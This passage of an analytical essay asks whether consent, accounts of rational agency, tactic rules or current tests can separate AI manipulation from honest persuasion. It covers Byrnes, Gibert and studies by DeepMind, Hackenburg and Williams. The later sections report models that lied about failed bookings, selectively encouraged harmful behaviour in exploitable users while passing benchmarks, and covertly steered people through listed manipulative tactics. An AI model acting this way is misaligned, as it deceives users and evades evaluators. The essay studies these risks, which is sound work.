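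Another constraint limits conflict between the layers of someone's preferences, from passing wants to lasting values. This constraint comes closest to separating the two prompts. The honest question may help the patient notice and resolve a conflict between her plan to have the operation and what she cares about most. But a slanted prompt could also remove the conflict by talking her out of every want that gives her a reason to live longer.

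## Whether consent or an account of rational agency can draw the line

Someone still has to judge whether a question helped the patient think or led her to give up what she wanted. The obvious judge is the patient. Her agreement might make an influence acceptable without anyone having to say what good reasoning is. The test could be whether she agreed beforehand, whether she approves afterwards, or whether she would approve if she knew more.

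### Agreeing in advance

Consent already separates legitimate acts from wrongful ones elsewhere. A surgeon's cut is treatment if the patient has agreed to it and assault if not. People also agree to have their minds influenced when they see a therapist or hire a coach. Consent allows for differences between people, too. One patient may want her assistant to calm her down if she panics, while another wants only the numbers.

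In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that there is a principled line between guidance and manipulation. Some readers replied with versions of a consent test. One said that manipulation becomes guidance, therapy or life coaching if people consent to it. Another would require consent only for changes in preferences. On this view, an AI that honestly says what it expects to happen needs no permission, even if the listener changes her plans. But an AI that could make someone enjoy salads more than burgers should ask first, even if he would probably say yes.

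Under this rule, the patient's assistant could send her the survival figures without asking first, but would need permission to ask what she wants the coming years to be like. This division is plausible, but it's hard to request permission for that question without more or less asking it.

The main difficulty with the consent test is that it may be circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. So to tell whether an influence was manipulation, we have to know whether the person validly consented to it, and that depends on whether anyone manipulated them into consenting.

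The assistant can't have spoiled her consent if she gave it before the assistant had any influence on her. A causal diagram can represent what she agreed to as a node $A$. If no directed path runs from any of the assistant's decisions to $A$, the assistant did not manipulate her into agreeing. We can check this from the graph alone, without defining manipulation. A message then passes if it falls within what $A$ allows.

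Suppose she writes down her terms before the assistant sends anything. The assistant must give survival and death rates together, with sources. It may ask open questions, but must not tell her stories or mention her children. These terms allow the honest figures and the honest question about the coming years, but rule out the slanted message, the guilt trip and the question about hospital corridors. Most people would want these verdicts, and reaching them requires no theory of reasoning.

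However, the check only rules out manipulation by the assistant. If the assistant's developer wrote the terms and hurried her into accepting them, the same circularity problem arises with the developer. One can add the developer's decisions to the diagram and require that no path runs from them either, but then she must get her terms from somewhere else.

The terms also have to be specific. If she asks only for "fair" messages, someone has to decide what is fair, and if she agrees to "text messages", she has agreed to any message the assistant texts her. If three sound studies report survival rates of 82% at small hospitals, 90% overall and 96% at the best hospitals, the assistant could send whichever study suited its purpose without breaking even her careful terms. She could add a rule about choosing studies, but only if she foresaw this kind of selective choice.

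Her terms may also go out of date. Suppose that after a week of conversation she says she would like to hear some stories after all. The assistant has already influenced her by then, so a strict test must exclude this new permission, and she remains bound by what she wanted when she knew least. A compromise would let her withdraw permission at any time but extend it only after talking to someone else.

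Another commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that consent to coaching or therapy settles much. Clients who consent are predicting that they will be glad of the changes, not agreeing to anything the coach might do, and quite a few later feel that their coach or therapist manipulated them. AI systems may make this prediction harder. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that users tend to treat the output of these systems as if it came from someone with intentions, even when they don't believe that it does. A patient might agree to use software that supplies figures and then find that it reassures her as a friend would.

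People also have unwritten expectations of each other. Patricia Greenspan suggests that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, which vary with the kind of relationship. This may be why the assistant that chose a poor diagnostic test for the patient seems more blameworthy than the prosecutor. But people have had little time to settle what they may expect of AI assistants, and the companies that sell them have a large say in it.

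### Approving afterwards

Some changes are hard to judge in advance. A student who finds poetry dull cannot easily tell what it would be like to love it, and people often thank a teacher whose methods they resented at the time. This is the best argument for asking people whether they consent after the influence, when they know what it did to them.

But the influence may have produced the approval. Byrnes points out that a brainwashed person would by definition be happy, in hindsight, about the brainwashing. The patient's case is less extreme but has the same structure. The slanted question and the honest question about the coming years leave her with the same new ratings, and by those ratings she is better off because the assistant asked. She therefore has as much reason to be grateful for the slanted question as for the honest one.

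Before asking whether she approves, we could tell her how the assistant chose its question. She might then resent the slant but still be glad of the result, and it isn't clear which reaction should count.

Approval afterwards also depends on luck. If a hundred patients with a 90% chance of survival accept the operation because of the slanted message, about ninety will survive and most of them will probably be pleased with the assistant, while those who die cannot object. But a patient who accepts after reading the honest figures and then has a painful complication may wish she had never seen them.

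One commenter suggests combining the two kinds of consent. People can sometimes work out which types of manipulation they would later approve of and agree to those in advance, though the commenter admits that this is rare. It would suit someone who has been through therapy before and knows what it does to her, but the patient has never had to make this decision.

### Approval by an informed self

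A third option is to ask what the patient would approve of if she were calm, had all the facts and had plenty of time to think. This removes the ignorance and panic that make actual consent unreliable. It also avoids relying on the approval of someone the influence has already changed.

Byrnes considers a version of this in which an AI counsels a person if it moves her towards what she would conclude by herself, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and manipulates her if it moves her away. By this definition the method doesn't matter. If the patient would come to prefer summers at home, the slanted question moves her towards that conclusion and counts as counsel. To distinguish it from the honest question, one has to ask her informed self about the method as well as the result.

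The main difficulty is that the answer depends on how a person becomes informed. Byrnes asks whether reflection has a well-defined result, whether someone would go mad given infinite time, and how many people would end up with true beliefs. The order in which a person learns things may matter too, since the first stories she hears may affect how she responds to later ones.

In a more careful proposal from the research group ARC Theory, as one commenter understands it, the AI takes an action only if the person's possible future selves like it on the whole, including the selves from futures in which the AI did something else. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. The selves who never saw it can ask an honest AI what that world would be like, and they hate it, so the AI doesn't show the advertisement. This improves on asking the person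 afterwards because it also counts the selves the advertisement didn't persuade.

But someone has to decide how many votes each self gets. Suppose a share $w$ of the votes goes to the patient's future selves who considered the question about the coming years, and the rest to those who never did. The first group rates the operation at 60 and declining at 85, and the second rates them at 90 and 80. On average, they rate the operation at $90 - 30w$ and declining at $80 + 5w$. If asking the question leads her to decline, the assistant should ask it whenever

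$$80 + 5w > 90 - 30w,$$

which means whenever $w$ is more than 2/7. Equal votes would therefore favour asking and a one-quarter share would not. Nothing in her situation fixes $w$, and the calculation comes out the same for the slanted question unless the selves also rate the method.

The commenter thinks the proposal would probably give terrible results if people relied only on future humans to judge extremely capable AIs. The hope is that people would have handed the judging to trustworthy AIs before then.

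### What an account of rational agency would have to specify

Consent was attractive partly because it seemed to make an account of good reasoning unnecessary. The alternative is to supply one. For the patient, it would have to answer questions such as these:

- How much should stories of recovery raise her estimate, if she doesn't know how the assistant chose them?
- When may she rely on the assistant without checking what it says?
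- If she reconsiders her life after a question, when is the result her own view and when is it only the mood of that afternoon?
- If she agrees to the operation for her children's sake, when has she weighed their feelings and when has she given in to pressure?

A causal model could include the answers by labeling the route through her understanding of the figures as her own reasoning and the route through her mood as something else. We could then calculate what she would believe if the mood route were closed. If the figures still brought her to 88% but the slanted message brought her only to 79%, the slanted message would have persuaded her by the wrong route.

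Labels on routes are too crude, though. Relief is an appropriate response to good news that is true, so some of what passes through her mood is reasonable. The label has to depend on the message as well as the route. The modeller then needs a second structural function, which gives the estimate $B^*_m$ that she *ought* to have after message $m$. A message passes if her actual estimate is close enough to it:

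$$|B_m - B^*_m| \le \varepsilon.$$

Bayes' rule could supply $B^*_m$ for beliefs but not for values, and someone also has to choose $\varepsilon$. Still, writing the function down lets other people inspect it and object to it, and ensures that the test is the same for every patient.

The second way is to add a term to the utility that the patient and her assistant share. The assistant loses $\lambda$ points whenever it bypasses her reasoning, whether or not she minds or finds out. If the effort of reading the honest figures takes 1 point off her utility, they are worth 89 and the slanted message is worth $90 - \lambda$, so any $\lambda$ above 1 makes the assistant honest. But if she never reads anything with numbers in it, the figures leave her at 75%, she declines, and she gets 80. The assistant will then slant its message unless $\lambda$ is more than 10.

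So $\lambda$ measures how much of her welfare the assistant may sacrifice to respect her reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several main positions on whether manipulation is wrong, and they correspond to different values of $\lambda$. If manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences, $\lambda$ has no upper limit. Few philosophers accept this, since it would forbid manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If manipulation is always a wrong but other considerations can outweigh it, $\lambda$ is finite. If it isn't wrong at all in some settings, such as games or the theatre, $\lambda$ is zero there. Marcia Baron defends a combination of the last two views.

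Giving anyone the authority to write these functions and terms is risky. The encyclopedia entry notes that people can use the idea that manipulation undermines choice to justify overriding others' choices, especially those of people with little power. It cites Sarah Skwire's complaint that two economists called certain sales practices manipulative because they found the customers' decisions irrational. If doctors who value long life above everything wrote $B^*$ and its counterpart for values, the patient's preference for summers at home might count as evidence that someone had manipulated her.

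### Whether autonomy is what manipulation harms

An account of rational agency is worth developing only if manipulation is wrong because it damages someone's agency. Many people assume it is wrong for that reason, but the philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy".

Buss's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, has two parts. First, a manipulator doesn't take away the victim's ability to choose, and usually relies on it. The patient who reads the slanted message still compares the risk with the life she would have without the operation, and decides. Second, a rational, autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves, and may require, behaviour we could call manipulative.

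One reply to the first part is that autonomy includes being able to achieve the ends one has chosen, and that false beliefs and pressure reduce this ability. The reply works well when the patient's true chance of survival is 60%, because the slanted message leads her to an operation she would not want if she knew the facts. It works less well when her chance is 90%, because the slanted message leads her to the choice that best serves her ends.

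One could reply to the second part that manipulation is not wrongful if an autonomous person would accept it. This may be true of courtship, but it makes whether manipulation is wrongful depend on what the person would accept, and therefore on hypothetical consent.

On Massimo Renzo's account, manipulation need not take any ability away from the victim. It wrongs her by making her capacity to choose a tool for the manipulator's own ends. Renzo says this applies even when she is manipulated for her own good. The manipulator has then adopted her happiness as an end, but hasn't left her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This closely describes the assistant with the patient's utility function, and it suggests why sharing her goals is not enough.

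*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist reason is that it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation best with the choices of outsiders who lack critical information. In the patient's case, the assistant knows the odds better than she does, so the welfarist objection to slanting a message about survival is weak. The objection is much stronger when the assistant tries to change how much she values a summer at home. If we stipulate that the assistant knows her utility function exactly, only the Kantian objection applies to a slanted message that serves her interests.

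In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Sophie Gibert (2023) rejects an assumption most of these views share, that one can say what makes manipulation wrong without mentioning any other wrong. She holds that this wrong is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". In a summary on the sociology website Soziopolis, she says these are rights against interference by other people, not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

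Gibert's view could simplify the patient's case. A patient plausibly has a right that anyone advising her about an operation tell her that people die from it. The slanted message infringes this right and the honest figures do not, however either affects her reasoning. The judge may have no such right against the prosecutor. It is much harder to say which right the guilt trip infringes, since it contains no lie and withholds nothing. The encyclopedia entry raises the general challenge that Gibert has to find an infringed right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and that there must be independent reason to think that right exists.

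*Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, argues that the more important question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. It also objects that her examples of manipulation that is not wrong in itself come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people disagree about whether manipulative tactics are acceptable. Her intuitions about these examples therefore won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share them.

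If Gibert is right, adding an account of rational agency to a causal model would make the model detect the wrong thing. The model would need a list of rights instead. This is still a moral input, but it may be easier to write down, because "mention the death rate" is much more specific than "respect her reasoning".

### Sceptics about the line

Some alignment researchers suspect that no account can draw the line because no line exists. One argument is that anyone explaining something difficult has to simplify it, leave things out, and emphasise whatever will help the listener, and a clever manipulator does the same. Truthfulness doesn't separate the explainer from the manipulator, since even the order of true statements can mislead. The only remaining difference is whether the listener understands the situation better afterwards. This is hard to measure, and an AI that we reward for it is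 again aiming at a state of someone's mind.

The last step seems the weakest, because teachers aim at understanding too. The argument still leaves two possible safeguards. Developers can forbid the worst practices, since extreme manipulation clearly differs from explanation, and an AI whose values are close to ours should need to manipulate us less. The patient's case shows a limit to relying on shared values, because an assistant with exactly her values had no reason to prefer the honest message.

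Byrnes gives a deeper reason for doubt. He thinks people's idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken idea of free will. We picture a choice as starting in the person who makes it, with no earlier cause. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the event back to Bob's will instead of hers, and say that he manipulated her. But every human desire has earlier causes, including biology, circumstances and other people. The better an AI can predict people, the less use it will have for the idea that their choices begin with them.

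He adds that the words partly express approval or disapproval, because people call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. People who become good at influencing others tend to describe what they do in flattering terms, as in the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI that aimed to avoid manipulation but also had another long-term goal might gradually shift people's norms towards that goal while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

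Byrnes goes through the alternatives he knows of and finds a problem with each:

| Proposal | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| Penalise any change from the values the person would have had if the AI had done nothing | Even true information can change what someone wants |
| Move her towards what she would conclude after ideal reflection | Nobody knows how to give an AI of the kind he studies such an abstract goal |
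| Make the AI indifferent to what she ends up wanting | It could not explain anything new and difficult well without caring whether she understood |
| Let the AI learn to avoid being manipulated itself, and extend this to humans | An AI with a fixed goal only has to protect that goal, whereas people are still working out what they want |
| Define an agent as something that reaches predictable ends by unpredictable means | Someone brainwashed into a new goal, who pursues it cleverly, is still an agent |
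| Minimise the AI's impact | Good advice can have as much impact as manipulation |
| Learn from people's judgements of good and bad interactions | The AI could gradually change those judgements |

His conclusion is tentative, and he limits it to AI that works like a human brain. He offers no opinion about language models.

Max Harms, who suggested the first proposal in the table as a stopgap, replied that it should apply only to what people want for its own sake. An AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes her plans, but should not tell her harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs, which might change how much she cares about them. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection. Under Harms's rule, the patient's assistant could correct a mistake about how long recovery takes, but could not ask her either question about the coming years.

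The most direct reply to Byrnes is that a choice can be someone's own even though it has causes, which philosophers call compatibilism. One commenter said that an action is free to the extent that the most important part of its explanation ends in the person's own psychology, not in her surroundings or someone else's scheming. This seems right. Even if all of a person's choices have causes, the causes may not all be alike, so Byrnes's argument proves less than it appears to. But a compatibilist has to say which causes make a choice the person's own, so this reply still needs an account of rational agency.

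Another commenter suggests asking the AI to aim for people to understand the evidence fully, without caring what they conclude from it. The patient's assistant would succeed if the patient could say how many patients survive, how many die, and how anyone knows. The figures achieve this, unlike the slanted message. The assistant could still influence her by choosing which evidence to explain, as the prosecutor did.

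The most interesting reply uses a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about trusting one's own future opinions. Let $P_{\text{now}}$ be someone's present probabilities and $P_{\text{later}}$ her future ones. She trusts the process that will change her mind about $X$ if, for every value $r$,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(X \mid P_{\text{later}}(X) = r\big) = r.$$

In words, if she learned that she would later put the probability at $r$, she would put it at $r$ now. People don't always trust their future opinions like this. Someone who expects to get drunk, for example, doesn't trust the confidence she will later have that she can drive. The commenter calls a change of mind "legitimate" if it satisfies the principle. He thinks this explains why people avoid heroin even though they know they would want more of it if they tried it.

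Suppose the patient knows that vivid stories carry her away. If she learned that reading the figures would bring her to 88%, she would accept 88% now. If she learned that an assistant that always slants would bring her to 97%, she would stay at 75%, because the assistant would bring her to 97% whatever the facts were. The principle therefore separates the two messages. It also implies that the prosecutor does not manipulate the judge, since the judge would accept her later estimate of 50% in advance.

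To extend the idea to values, we can ask whether she would now accept the ratings she will have later. She might well accept them if she knew they would come from several days' thought about an open question, but reject the same ratings if she knew they would come from a loaded one. The test then gives different verdicts on two questions that have identical effects on her.

But the verdicts depend on her opinion of each process, so a patient who trusts a charlatan will approve of whatever he does to her. An assistant could also earn her trust and then exploit it. The commenter concedes that the principle does not explain what makes a change legitimate, and expects the answer to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes agrees that "legitimate" is probably a better word than "not manipulative", but does not think it amounts to a definition.

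### Forbidding particular tactics

Lawyers and regulators can't wait for this argument to end. Barnhill's advice to examine the specific feature that people complain about, and Sunstein's view that a law needs only an approximate definition, suggest making rules against particular tactics. For an assistant that advises patients, the rules might be:

- Do not give a survival rate without the death rate.
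- Do not invent a deadline.
- Do not mention the feelings of relatives unless the patient asks.
- Do not make one option harder to choose than it needs to be, which Sunstein calls "sludge".

Someone can check most of these rules by reading the messages, without modelling the patient's mind. People who disagree about what manipulation is can also agree on the rules. Barnhill's approach would justify each rule separately. The first prevents false impressions and the third prevents undue pressure, so nobody has to show that the two have anything in common. The sceptics can accept such rules too, since they agree that the extreme cases are different.

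An agent that gains from influencing people will look for tactics that a list of rules doesn't cover. Suppose a clinic still rewards the assistant for every acceptance. If the rules forbid one-sided stories, it can quote the study from the best hospitals, and if they forbid that, it can bring up the operation on days when the patient is in pain. Each rule removes one tactic but leaves the incentive in place. Human salespeople do this too, but an AI that talks to millions of patients can try far more variations. Rules will work better for an assistant that gains little from the patient's decision, which is one reason to combine them with changes to its training objective.

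Rules also need exceptions. Mentioning her children can be a guilt trip, but it would be a kindness if she had forgotten that her daughter was getting married the week of the operation. A rule that forbids the guilt trip and allows the kindness has to refer to the remark's purpose or its relevance to her decision, and someone has to judge both.

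## How tests of current AI models tell persuasion from manipulation

Recent studies test AI models for manipulation by looking for particular tactics in what a model writes, measuring how much it changes people's minds, or asking raters to judge its messages. Their results often disagree.

### From a definition to a list of tactics

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Google DeepMind later adapted this definition for its tests. Neither this definition nor the paper's roughly standard definition of rational persuasion mentions intention.

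They concede that this distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because many conversations contain both kinds of influence. A fitness coach might cite the proven health benefits of exercise and also shame a client about their body. So they list the mechanisms through which AI systems persuade people, and rank them by how likely the process itself is to harm someone's autonomy:

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
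|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, threats, social pressure | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Simulating emotions, using a human name | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Framing, defaults, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
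| Personalisation | Remembering facts about the user, adapting to their views | Lower |

These are mechanisms of persuasion in general, so finding one in a message doesn't show that the message is manipulative. A polite assistant may be giving honest advice. The surgeon who mentions survival instead of death is using framing, and the slanted message to the patient is cherry-picking. But El-Sayed and colleagues describe cherry-picking as omitting relevant information or sharing it selectively, which almost any adviser has to do to some extent. They call the ranking "not an exact science".

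For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers consulted outside experts and chose eight tactics, or "manipulative cues", to count. These are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, "othering and maligning" (turning people against another group), making someone doubt the people and institutions around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, but they count cues whether or not the model used them deliberately.

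Some of the cue definitions contain the kind of norm that a causal model lacks. An appeal to fear, for example, must stimulate "excessive" negative emotions by exaggerating or inventing dangers. The definition of an appeal to guilt has no such qualification and covers making someone feel that they have done something wrong. In Barnhill's example, it therefore includes Janice's guilt about both embezzling and the holiday.

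Cherry-picking is not one of the eight cues. The guilt trip about the patient's children would count as manipulative, but the slanted message about her operation would probably not, because nothing in it frightens, shames or hurries her.

### Whether more tactics meant more influence

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, how to divide an investment between two fictitious funds, or which of two fictitious food supplements to take. Some participants then discussed the question with the model for at least five turns, and the rest read a set of cards. Everyone then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

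For both groups that talked to the model, the researchers gave it a hidden instruction to argue for one side. For one group, they also told it to use manipulative cues ("explicit steering"). For the other, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone ("non-explicit steering").

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. With explicit steering, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% without it. But the two versions changed people's minds on policy about equally often. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the side the model or cards favoured, among those who started on the other side.

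| Topic | Cards | Model, non-explicit steering | Model, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The difference between the two versions of the model was statistically significant only for health. The model may have done badly on health because its safety training made it cautious, and participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. The cards about supplements also seem to have been unusually persuasive, perhaps because they claimed to quote other users.

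Participants were more likely to move towards the model's position if it maligned other groups or raised doubts about the people and institutions around them, and less likely if it appealed to fear or guilt. These correlations are weak evidence of the cues' effects, because the researchers did not assign these cues at random. The model might have used guilt more often when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective. The researchers also did not correct the results for the number of correlations they tested.

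The measure of influence doesn't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, which is why the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy". It also depends on the baseline. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the model's influence might have looked larger against a group that read nothing.

The cue count also leaves out the hidden instruction. If manipulation is hidden influence, every conversation with the model is suspect, including those without cues. Many participants don't seem to have noticed the influence. Those who discussed policy rated the model's balance and objectivity at an average of 3.7 out of 5 with non-explicit steering and 3.5 with explicit steering.

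The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The researchers could not ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so they measured smaller effects. They argue that testers should also count manipulative behaviour that does no further damage, because the attempt itself wrongs people and testers can observe it before a model is released.

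### How well raters agree

Google DeepMind's researchers used another language model to label whether each reply contained a cue, and compared its labels with those of people. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set, mostly replies that an earlier version had flagged, it matched human raters only 57% of the time.

The researchers then asked experts to label a small number of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the experts scored 0.15 with the language model and slightly below 0 with ordinary raters. The researchers conclude that the model may have learned a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. But 0.15 is very low, so it might equally show that nobody can apply the definitions consistently to hard cases.

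*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports the same problem with a longer list of 17 tactics. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs at all. The team gave up on classifying the text and had the manipulative agent record which tactic it planned to use before writing each reply. This is a reliable record of the plan, but it isn't available for a system that somebody else built, and planned flattery may read as ordinary politeness.

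Better training data might help models tell persuasion from manipulation. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, found no dataset that labelled examples as rational persuasion or manipulation, and planned to build one from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. The plan assumes that manipulation works through fast, automatic thinking and rational persuasion through slow, deliberate thinking. However, the same comment might prompt deliberate thinking in one reader and an automatic reaction in another, so a single label for the comment would be wrong for one of them.

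### Persuading people with a lot of information

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI systems are. They told the systems to persuade by providing information and did not prompt them to use manipulative tactics. In their main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

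Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points out of 100 more than an unrelated chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it could produce quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When they limited the AI in a follow-up experiment to replies about as long and as slow as the debaters', its advantage over debaters who had since practised against it disappeared.

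This result is some of the clearest causal evidence in the research on AI persuasion. It shows that length and speed together affect persuasiveness, but not how much each contributes. Other evidence is less clear. After practising, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

It is hard to say whether this counts as rational persuasion. It seems to meet El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, if the claims were true and relevant. The AI's advantage was larger among people who knew less about the issue, as one would expect if they were learning something. But those people are also the least able to notice what a persuader has left out, and nobody can check several hundred words of claims in every reply. A persuader who gives someone many true facts on one side resembles both a good teacher and the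 assistant that sends the patient only stories of recovery.

One test would be to have the same AI argue opposite sides to similar groups of people. If each group moved equally far toward the side it heard, their opinions would be following the persuader more than the evidence. The Google DeepMind researchers assigned their model to either side of each policy, so their design would allow this comparison. The result would still be hard to interpret when both sides have good arguments.

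### What training for approval can teach

Both Google DeepMind's model and the agent in the disclosure study pursued hidden goals because researchers told them to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a model can also learn manipulative behaviour from an incentive to win approval. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

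Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training:

- *Therapy.* Users described a temptation, such as drug use, and approved of replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them.
- *Booking.* The model's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and rated the model better if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
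- *Politics.* The model learned to agree strongly with whatever views the user seemed to hold.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful impulses, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It therefore scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

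The usual remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying. But the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This question contains no falsehood or threat, and a rater who didn't know that the booking tool had failed might well think it considerate.

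The model's written reasoning almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so they don't treat it as proof of intent.

The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice scenario is unrealistic. They found similar effects in other models, but only up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also point to a study by Wen and others from about the same time, in which training on real people's judgments led models to mislead those people about factual and coding questions. These results show that the incentive can produce the behaviour, but not how often it does in products people use.

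The therapy results also show why an incentive to influence people isn't enough to identify manipulation. In a single training run with one reward, the model learned to give good advice to 98% of its users and dangerous advice to the rest.

### Telling people about the tactics

In the awareness test, an influence is suspect if it stops working once its target knows how it works. The experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* comes close to this test on real people. An AI agent advised 488 participants on topics they were unsure about, such as managing money, while secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. About half saw only the conversation. The others also got a warning after the agent's third reply, labels on its manipulative replies, and optional explanations of each tactic and the hidden motive it might serve.

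Participants moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. With the warnings, they also rated the agent as less ethical and its advice as more biased. Their intention to act on the advice fell less than their opinion of the agent did.

Participants knew about the manipulation but did not often confront it. The researchers classified 1,927 of the participants' messages and found that about 40% continued the conversation without resisting, while fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives. Participants more often argued with what the agent said or explained why it didn't fit their circumstances.

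Telling people about the tactics made them much less effective, but the experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. Participants learned what tactics the agent was using and what it might be after, and saw a prominent notice that it could be manipulative. The notice alone might have made them distrust everything the agent said. The experiment had no honest agent, so it can't show whether a similar notice would also have made people reject good advice, as the patient who distrusts AI did.

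### Whether any of these tests uses a causal criterion

All four experimental studies use causal methods to find out what influences people or models. They change the persuader, the length of its replies, the users it trains on, or what people know about it, and compare the results. But they don't use these comparisons to decide which influence is manipulative. The DeepMind study uses a list of cues and a language model for that, and the disclosure study uses the agent's own instructions and plan. Williams and colleagues decided in advance which simulated users a model could exploit, and used another language model to judge many of its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion and didn't need to separate it from manipulation.

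These methods would disagree about the patient's assistant. The last row of the table gives the earlier results of the awareness test.

| Measure | Honest figures | Slanted message | Guilt trip about her children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process: does it contain one of the eight cues? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Outcome: does it change her choice, compared with silence? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Awareness: does telling her how it works undo the effect? | No | Yes | No |

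The outcome measure can't separate any of the messages. Counting cues catches the guilt trip but misses the slanted message, and the awareness test does the opposite. Raters would probably object to both, but their low agreement on hard cases suggests that they might not object consistently, particularly if they didn't know what the slanted message left out.

One comparison by Williams and colleagues suggests a causal criterion that doesn't depend on the patient's awareness. They showed the trained model two almost identical users who differed mainly in character traits, and it gave harmful encouragement only to the one it had learned to exploit. A tester could similarly check whether an assistant's advice changes when the facts stay the same but the person becomes easier to sway. In the patient's case, the tester would check whether the assistant still sends recovery stories to someone whom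 stories don't move.

This test would have caught the therapy model, which passed ordinary benchmarks. But good advisers also adapt to people. A doctor may speak more gently to a frightened patient, for example. Someone would have to decide which adaptations exploit a weakness and which accommodate it. The test would miss a system that treats everyone equally badly, such as a booking assistant that tells every customer whose booking failed that it went through.

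The awareness test would be easier to improve. Researchers could repeat the disclosure experiment with four groups. Each would talk to either an honest or a manipulative agent, with or without an accurate account of how it chose its replies. If the account weakened only the manipulative agent's influence, that would be good evidence that disclosure can separate the two. If it weakened both equally, the experiment would mostly measure how much people distrust AI systems. Researchers would still have to decide beforehand which agent was honest.
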